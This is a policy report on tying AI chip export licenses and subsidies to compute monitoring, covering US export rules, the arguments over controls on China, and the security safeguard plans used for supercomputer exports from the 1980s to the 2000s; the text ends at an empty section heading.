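# Linking Chip Export Controls and Subsidies to Compute Monitoring

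## Export licenses, subsidies and what compute monitoring means

Compute monitoring is the collection and checking of information on where advanced AI chips are, who uses them and how much computing they do. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models, or the amount of calculation done with it. Companies that own these chips seldom have their own reason to give a government this information, so a government that wants it needs something to offer or withhold. It can use export licenses, which companies need to sell the chips lawfully to many foreign buyers, and subsidies, which pay part of the cost of making them. The government can attach a condition to either that opens the recipient's records or buildings to an oversight body, which receives and checks the information. This body may be an agency, an accredited auditor or, in some proposals, an international organization.

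Much of the practice is American, because American companies design most of these chips and the US government claims legal authority over where they go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Its classifications 3A090 and 4A090 define which data-center processors count as advanced AI chips.

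### Why chips are easier to regulate than software or data

Building a large AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone with a network connection can copy across a border in minutes. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers, and each chip can be in only one place at a time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is an appealing target for regulation. It is detectable, because training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because arithmetic operations can be counted, and the count roughly indicates what a model can do. Better algorithms make the count an even less accurate guide by getting more out of the same hardware, and Ansari lists this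 among the main threats to any policy built on compute.

Few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Many more firms are involved in selling the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, while others buy through a handful of large distributors that supply small resellers around the world. A regulator can therefore account for almost every advanced chip when it leaves the factory but may lose track of it within two sales.

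Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone knowing where a chip went after the sale and who is using it, yet provide no way to find out. Monitoring conditions are an attempt to provide one. Ansari also expects the opportunity to shrink, because chipmaking may become less concentrated before the more ambitious monitoring technology can be developed and spread.

### How a US export control works

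Congress gave BIS its principal powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, cites the Act as the agency's authority to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorized exports and require licenses. BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

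Each entry on the list has a code. 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. BIS created both entries in October 2022 and revised the chip entry a year later. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency replaced a four-part performance test with two simpler paragraphs. It also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries so that equally powerful products listed under different headings would also be controlled.

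Listing an item does not by itself forbid its sale. The seller has to work out from the item, destination, buyer and intended use whether the transaction needs a license. If it does, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. For some destinations the policy is a "presumption of denial", which means BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. For others BIS decides case by case. License exceptions are standing permissions that let anyone who meets their terms proceed without applying. A license condition is a duty that a license imposes on the seller or the buyer, such as reporting or admitting inspectors.

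These controls would be easy to evade if they covered only shipments from the United States, so they also apply to reexports and to transfers within a single foreign country. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A Singapore company that resells American servers to a customer in Vietnam is making a reexport and may need a US license, even though neither party is American.

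Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and need never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can still make them subject to US regulations. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is covered if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Leading chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, so the rule covers far more than American brands. The seller then determines separately, in the usual way, whether a particular shipment needs a license.

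The version of the rule for advanced AI chips used to depend on where the chips were going. In January 2025, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, BIS extended it to every destination. The extension was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme that the next administration declined to enforce. BIS formally withdrew most of the scheme in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, a decision that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) counts as a major development in its own right.

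Destinations still matter because BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and treats the groups differently. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* takes the list from the State Department, whose version prevails if the two differ. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, and the chip rules name Macau separately alongside D:5. Many of the chip rules also apply to companies based on where they are headquartered, wherever the chips are. These rules treat a subsidiary in Malaysia like a Chinese company if its ultimate parent is in Beijing.

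#### The knowledge standard

Much of a seller's liability depends on what it knew. BIS defines knowledge as including both positive knowledge of a fact and awareness that the fact is very likely true or very likely to become true. Ignoring known facts or deliberately avoiding learning more counts as evidence of that awareness. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, the definition targets willful blindness, and its wording has been in the export rules since 1996. US anti-bribery law has had the same standard since 1988, mainly to catch companies that pay bribes through agents. Chip smuggling is closely comparable because smuggled chips also tend to pass through middlemen.

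Avellar and Grunewald explain that, in practice, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens to chips after a resale unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them to a place or user the rules do not authorize. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions, for example when an order is out of proportion to the buyer's stated needs or a configuration does not suit the declared location. It may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the subject. The reseller is liable too, even if it is foreign. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own authority, while the Justice Department pursues criminal cases through indictment and extradition.

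Monitoring would change this position for sellers. A company that receives regular reports on where its chips are will find it much harder to claim later that it did not know they had moved.

### Measuring chips: total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each of the values the chip works on:

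TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This "dense" figure excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed. The chip's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 runs at about half the speed, so the product is almost the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision.

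In January 2026, BIS made chips eligible for case-by-case review for sale to China if their TPP was below 21,000, their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter met a list of other requirements. TPP can also be added up across all the chips in a building. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which is above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in a data center over a network without possessing them.

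TPP measures capacity, the work a chip could do in a second, while the work it has done is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Avellar and Grunewald relate the two by multiplying operations per second by time to get total operations. A thousand H100s running at full speed perform about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second and would need about 58 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training computation above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak speed and take longer. A limit on TPP restricts how much capacity a customer can have at any moment. Restricting how much computation the customer does with it over a month or a year takes a limit on FLOP, and somebody has to keep a running record to enforce that limit.

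### The form of a monitoring condition

An ordinary license determines whether goods may be shipped, while a monitoring condition creates obligations that can continue after they arrive. A monitoring condition has four parts: a benefit, a duty to be monitored, a body that checks compliance, and a penalty.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China combines a benefit, conditions, checks and a consequence for not certifying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider an export application on its merits instead of presuming denial. In return, the exporter must certify that the buyer runs rigorous know-your-customer checks on its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the United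 States, and BIS has committed to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certification. If an exporter will not certify, BIS presumes denial. The laboratory verifies only what the chips can do, so BIS relies initially on the exporter and the buyer for information about how the buyer screens remote users.

Subsidies can take the same form, but they bind differently. An export license rests on public law, which applies whether or not a person has agreed to it. Avellar and Grunewald quote official US guidance that "the law follows the goods", so a reseller in a third country can commit a violation without having signed anything. A subsidy condition rests on an agreement between the government and the company that takes the money, and it binds nobody else. A chipmaker that dislikes the terms can decline the grant. A data center operator that later buys the chips is bound only if the chipmaker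 has to include the condition in its sales contracts.

Breaching an export license can lead to fines, prosecution and the loss of future supply, and the threat recurs each time a buyer wants a new generation of chips. Breaching a subsidy condition usually means the government recovers the money (a clawback), so the penalty tends to be limited by the size of the grant.

One advantage of subsidies is that their conditions can apply to chips used inside the United States as well as anywhere else. Export controls apply when chips leave the country or change hands abroad, so they largely don't cover a chip that an American company buys and runs in Virginia. The two bodies of law also share some language. The rule governing grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 statute that subsidizes American chip factories, defines "knowingly" in nearly the same words that BIS uses to define knowledge (*§ 231.106*,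 in CustomsMobile's online copy of the federal code).

Public law is hard to enforce at a distance. BIS may have jurisdiction over a server in a foreign warehouse but no practical way of seeing it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation from the government concerned, because it requires access to company records and perhaps on-site inspections. An export license can help by making the buyer's consent to such access a condition of receiving the chips.

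### Location, user and use

"Monitoring" can refer to three different inquiries, and a condition that provides for one of them may leave the others untouched.

Monitoring a chip's location means checking whether it is still where its license requires it to be. An inspector can do this in person by comparing the serial numbers in a data center's racks with those on the export papers. A server can also time a chip's signed reply to estimate how far away the chip is, a technique known as ping-based location verification.

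Checking the user means finding out who has the chips or is renting time on them, and who owns or controls that company. For example, a seller might search corporate filings and find that a newly founded buyer belongs, through two holding companies, to a firm on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign parties that need special licenses.

Use refers to what the chips are doing. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of compute for its line of business. That proves nothing, but it is a reason to ask what the laboratory is running.

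A chip's location and owner do not show who is using it. Chips may sit in the authorized building, under the authorized owner, while a prohibited company on another continent rents them over the internet. An inspector counting serial numbers would not detect this.

Location, users and use also differ in how well anyone can check them. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. Four of the six methods for checking location rate as at least moderately invasive, but three of the six earn the top rating for effectiveness: on-site inspection, short-notice requests to send back a particular chip, and the timing of replies. Neither of the two methods for checking users rates above medium. For use, comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business rates low, since a front company can choose a business that explains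 the demand, and auditing the compute that cloud providers supply rates medium. These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, not the results of trials. One would still expect location to be easier to check than use, because a chip is a physical object and its use leaves few outward signs. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most dangerous uses may not need exceptional amounts of compute, so a system that looks for heavy consumption would miss them.

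Legal labels do not always follow these distinctions. Under the regulations, the November 2026 rule on remote access is an "end-use" control. But according to Morrison Foerster, it is triggered by knowledge that a data center will supply more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. To comply, a data center operator has to find out who its customers are and how much capacity each of them gets, but does not need to learn anything about the models they train.

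## National-interest arguments for tying chips to monitoring

Monitoring costs sellers money and may put off their customers, so a government that wants to require it has to justify it. The arguments made in Washington mostly concern U.S. interests: keeping chips from China, selling more of them elsewhere, getting security in return for public money, and knowing who has enough compute to train a dangerous system. Some researchers add that checks built for exports could later help verify an international agreement.

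### Denying chips to a rival

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China because they strengthen the armed forces and AI laboratories of whoever has them. Middlemen can get around the restriction as long as nobody tracks the chips after the first sale, so sellers should have to check where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* makes this argument for a bill that would require such checks. Dorsey (2026) makes a similar argument in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary that the conservative Heritage Foundation republished.

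The military part of the argument is weaker than the part about laboratories. One of the Action Fund's examples is a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because its chip software powered simulations of hypersonic missiles for the Chinese military. Tracking chips would not have caught that company, because it supplied software. Even imperfect enforcement can limit how many leading models a country trains, since each takes tens of thousands of chips, but a weapons laboratory might need far fewer.

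Keeping chips from China is also a reason to track them in third countries, such as Malaysia, from which they might be sent on to China. But it doesn't justify selling monitored chips to China, because even a perfectly accurate location report would only confirm that China has them. Dorsey accepts this and presents location checks as a supplement to export controls.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

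Chips are easier to count than capabilities, and the controls have limited China's chip supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which express a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as a multiple of the H100's.

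| Epoch AI's figures for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed, trillions of operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 (Ascend 950DT) | 8 (B300) |

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and with Chinese-made memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls on machines and memory cause much of this shortage. Monitoring finished chips would affect the American chips that China still obtains, but it would not further limit Huawei's production.

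Some advocates understate how many AI chips Huawei can make. The Action Fund puts the company's capacity at 200,000 a year, while Epoch AI puts its 2025 production at 800,000. But much of that production used foreign circuits and memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Critics of the controls have some evidence too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls hindered innovation at the affected firms, which spent more on research and filed more patents. But spending and patents measure effort, and a company that loses its suppliers has to try harder. The production figures are better evidence of what that effort has achieved so far.

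The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips, and it shrank during 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 10% to 15% on average over the preceding year, 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. These percentages are hard to convert into time, because a few points on a difficult test can take months to gain. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

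Chinese laboratories have come close to their American rivals with much less compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits better algorithms and model designs, and concludes that the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint is out of date. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. The example fits that conclusion poorly, though, because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on Nvidia H800s, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes, and Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. American laboratories can also use efficient methods, and can apply them to many more chips. Despite the gains in efficiency, Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge that they are short of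 compute, according to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute.

Copying is another explanation for the narrow gap between Chinese and American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on such models, although *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports analysts' view that copying is not the only explanation. If the committee is right, the narrow gap doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because training the original models required it, but withholding chips delays Chinese laboratories less. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls also can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

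The controls have probably delayed Chinese laboratories by months rather than years, although nobody can observe how they would have done with free access to American chips. That is close to the forecast in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them."

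### Selling more by checking more

Nvidia and other exporters have more to gain from the trade argument. BIS holds back some sales because it cannot tell an honest foreign buyer from one that will pass the chips on. If the seller could show where the chips are, BIS could approve the honest buyer's order and rely on monitoring instead of a ban. The Action Fund says BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which create demand for Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which lead to more smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) calls location checks essential to spreading American AI technology worldwide without helping adversaries.

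This reasoning works when the only concern is what happens to the chips after delivery. Its weakness is political, because officials don't have to approve more exports once they have better information. They might approve fewer if the reports revealed more diversion than they had suspected.

The argument has to take a different form for sales to China, because there the United States objects to the buyer. Supporters of these sales hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The January 2026 decision to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, tested that hope.

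*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. US restrictions were still limiting Nvidia's supply during these months, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new policy.

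Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 matches an H100 in processing speed, so those chips amount to roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Beijing left that much compute in storage during a shortage, so it evidently puts a high value on independence from American suppliers.

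In February, Tang and Tran predicted in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that H200 sales would ease China's shortage in the short term without altering its drive to build its own chips. So far, relaxing export controls has not kept China on American hardware, although individual companies still want it, and several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

#### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

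Opponents of monitoring fear that every extra condition makes Chinese chips more attractive. Tang and Tran argue that tighter checks on customers raise a foreign government's counterintelligence concerns, so each layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which American firms have influence over China's AI industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls have unintentionally made China's push for self-sufficiency more unified and urgent.

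The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors strict controls, replies that Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough chips to meet demand at home or abroad, and that Beijing will create a market for their chips whatever the United States sells. Events in 2026 support both claims. The shortage also limits the risk in other countries, because a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia who dislikes American conditions cannot simply order a comparable number of Huawei chips.

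The quality of the American chip also matters, because buyers can more easily accept burdensome conditions on a chip with no local equal. Leading Chinese chips outperform Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, according to Morgan Stanley data in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. But the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate that Tang and Tran cite.

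Nvidia still has twice the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips in the generation now arriving, but that advantage may not last. Between 2017 and 2025 the bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24% a year, against 13% for others, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* considered parity possible as early as this generation. For the rest of this decade, monitoring seems unlikely to drive many customers away from American firms, because buyers lack a comparable alternative without conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses China's chip shortage to argue against selling to it, on the grounds that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

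### Whether buyers would trust monitored chips

Buyers with no good alternative to monitored chips may still resent them and look for other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives two precedents. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys it would hold, and European and Asian firms responded by marketing alternatives on privacy grounds. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about American control through its software. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to market themselves similarly as neutral suppliers. China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip.

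Supporters of location checks reply that a chip reporting its approximate location gives nobody access to the customer's data and cannot be switched off remotely. This is a fair answer to the Clipper comparison if independent engineers can confirm it. But it does not address the concern behind the F-35 decisions about depending on a foreign government's continued goodwill.

In 2026, a US government letter required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, and foreign customers did not regain the more widely used one until July 1. The episode did not involve chip monitoring, but a foreign ministry deciding whether to accept American hardware with reporting duties attached will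 remember how quickly a license requirement cut off paying customers. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, citing American unpredictability. Making location checks safer through better engineering would not make US policy more predictable.

### Public money and private advantage

The case for subsidy conditions is that a government helps pay for a chip factory because it expects a gain in security that the market would not provide. If the factory's chips end up with an adversary, taxpayers have paid to make themselves less secure, so it is reasonable to require the company to help track the chips. Congress used similar reasoning in the CHIPS Act, which limits how far subsidized companies may expand chipmaking in China, but that condition applies to factories, not finished chips.

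This is hard to dispute in principle but less useful in practice, because the subsidy recipient often lacks the information that monitoring requires. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC knows how many chips it made and for which designer, but not which data center bought them or who rents time there. A subsidy condition could yield a reliable count of chips leaving the factory, but anything further would depend on the terms of later sales contracts.

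Export controls can also bring in public money. Tang and Tran explain that testing H200s in an American laboratory allows the United States to collect a 25% tariff, because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country on their way to China. Other terms protect domestic supply. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold to comparable US users. The Action Fund also includes domestic supply in its security case, arguing that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms.

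One way to separate commercial from security motives is to ask which conditions would still make sense if the buyer posed no threat. A tariff or priority for American customers would, but a search for military-linked users of the chips would not. Commercial terms can be legitimate, but they give foreign buyers reason to doubt the security terms that accompany them, and they give the government a financial interest in approving sales that its inspectors might question. Chatham House complains that successive administrations have treated chips as a prize to restrict or to bargain with. Allies have difficulty planning around conditions that are open to bargaining.

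### Early warning

A government may want to know where compute is even if it doesn't want to stop anyone from having it. Training the most capable AI systems takes more compute than most organizations have, and some of those systems could do serious harm. A government that knows who could build such a system has time to ask questions or prepare, so it should collect the information. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, comes close to this argument. It says that even if Washington doesn't intend to obstruct China's use of compute, it cannot know what that use is without something like know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

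China's share of the world's AI compute is poorly known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented capacity. A later estimate from customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, gives China about 10% of the compute added since 2022. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. That gap of about 1.3 million is larger than most countries' entire stock. Running together at full speed, that many H100s could reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over an hour, although chips scattered among many owners could not work together like that.

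Outsiders can learn something about large data centers without any license condition, because big sites are difficult to hide. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Dispersed and rented compute is harder to track. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened described how a customer could split a sensitive job across roughly ten clusters. To catch this, a regulator would have to lower its reporting threshold about tenfold, which would cover many more ordinary users and might require cloud companies to compare accounts, payment details and patterns of use.

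Conditions on American exports also do not cover the chips that China makes for itself. An early-warning system based on those conditions would become less informative as Huawei's production grew.

### Groundwork for an international agreement

If governments one day agree to limit the training of very powerful models, each would need to confirm that the others were complying. The tools for that will take years to develop, and export controls give governments a reason to pay for similar tools now. Ansari's survey treats regulatory compliance and treaty verification as two uses of the same hardware mechanisms. Ansari also quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes the chip controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

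Much of the engineering for export checks would carry over to a treaty, including ways for a chip to prove its identity, timing methods and tamper-resistant records. But an export check lets the seller's government monitor the buyer, while under a treaty each side would monitor the other, including chips that never crossed a border. Each side would also want to examine the checking software. A tool that the United States had used for years to deny China chips would be harder for China to accept. The case for export monitoring as groundwork for a treaty therefore favors designs that both sides can inspect from the beginning, though an enforcement agency may prefer to keep some of its methods secret from smugglers.

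### Where national interest and global safety part

An export-control officer and someone concerned about dangerous AI wherever it is built would want much of the same information: a count of chips from the factory onward, the locations of large clusters, and the names of the companies behind them. They would probably agree on most of the details for chips in third countries.

They would disagree about where monitoring should start. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, and that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's total, with Google alone owning about a quarter. A system that covers only exports leaves out most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model. A state has reason to want its rivals monitored and its own companies left alone, because monitoring exposes trade secrets and military projects and slows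 work down. China has equally strong reasons, so one-sided monitoring is a poor basis for asking it to open its data centers.

For those who want to deny China advanced chips, it is good news that the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have not reached Chinese laboratories. A safety advocate might prefer to see them in Chinese data centers under verifiable conditions, if the alternative is a Chinese industry running on domestic chips that no outsider can monitor. But sending the chips would strengthen the laboratories in the meantime, and Tang and Tran warn that the H200 conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

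Applying the same reporting threshold to a data center in Virginia as to one in Malaysia would do more for global safety than any export condition. American companies would bear most of the cost, and Congress would have to find a legal basis for it outside export law.

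## Supercomputer exports under supervision, 1980s to 2000s

From the 1980s, the United States let some foreign buyers have supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, if they restricted who used them, kept logs and admitted inspectors. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather can also help to design a nuclear weapon, so a buyer's stated purpose offered little assurance unless someone could check it. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), there were at first only a few such machines in the world, and American firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed to coordinate sales to third countries, which made it harder for buyers to avoid American terms by ordering from a Japanese company.

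### The Cray computers for India

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, but some Americans feared the technology would end up in the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock before negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards in December 1986. The US government approved a $20 million sale in October 1987, but only after India settled for the single-processor Cray X-MP/14 instead of the dual-processor X-MP/24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

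The machine went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it remained under direct US security until 1994 and that the terms barred space and nuclear research. In 1992 the Times of India complained that scientists had tried to use it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles but had failed to get access. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Cray officials cited the complaint as proof that the safeguards worked. The complaint suggests that supervisors could stop people who openly stated a military purpose, but someone who passed off missile work as weather research would have been harder to catch.

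A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials spent two years arguing over how to keep its computing power out of weapons programs, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the machine's technology was 11 years old and Cray could not find another buyer. Meanwhile, India had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, though far behind the best Cray models, and that its buyers included two Russian research institutes.

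Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, thought that India's need to build its own machine vindicated American policy, but Cray's trade director thought the US government had created a competitor. The Bangalore institute soon got American equipment anyway, when Digital Equipment Corporation shipped it a supercomputer in 1996, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

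### What a safeguard plan required

The Commerce Department set out its terms for such sales in a security safeguard plan, which the buyer signed as a condition of the license. The importing country's export control authorities sometimes certified the plan too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms as they stood after 2006. The buyer promised not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, for missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or for chemical or biological weapons plants. The buyer also needed permission to resell, move or upgrade the computer.

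The buyer's security staff did most of the daily work. They had to keep the computer in a secure building and monitor it around the clock, approve each user, and change passwords at unpredictable intervals. They also inspected programs where necessary and removed any that broke the license conditions. The computer's software had to record who used it, and the buyer had to keep at least two years of these logs. US officials could arrive at short notice to read the logs, analyze the programs and check the list of users.

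The plan also prohibited remote access unless the Commerce Department authorized it. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security said that each site might have to sign its own addendum if remote users could run any software they liked. In the bureau's model plan, *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, a fictional company in Atlantis vouches for all its remote users with a single signature. The bureau was already asking who used a computer remotely about two decades before its 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips.

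The seller's staff sometimes supervised exported supercomputers in place of American staff stationed permanently on site. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, a plan for a computer that several Israeli universities would share relied partly on Cray's personnel having access to it.

The weak point was government enforcement. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), asked the Commerce Department how it enforced these plans. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials replied that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's responsibility, which left the main check on a customer to a company that hoped to sell it another computer.

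### Performance thresholds and country tiers

The government decided which computers to control by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations per second. One H100 chip can perform about a million times as many, though on numbers with fewer bits.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. A January 1996 rule divided countries into four tiers.

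| Tier | Countries | Computers that needed a license in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia and others | None |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia, South Africa, parts of Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Fifty countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for civilian users |
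| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtually all, with a presumption of denial |

For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, a seller to a tier 3 country had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. This was especially difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

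One aim of the 1996 rule, as published in the Federal Register, was to track global sales. Sellers had to record the final user of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but GAO found the records incomplete. One company could not identify the final users of computers it had sold to foreign resellers. Another listed its resellers as the final users and gave "resale" as the purpose of several computers. Better records were possible, because a third company's contracts required resellers to identify the final customer and supply a statement of how that customer would use the computer.

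The higher thresholds also removed some computers from supervision. US officials had voted against selling a supercomputer to a secret Israeli military site, but after the change, machines below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan. The sale could then go ahead even though US personnel could not enter the site, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

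### American computers in Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories

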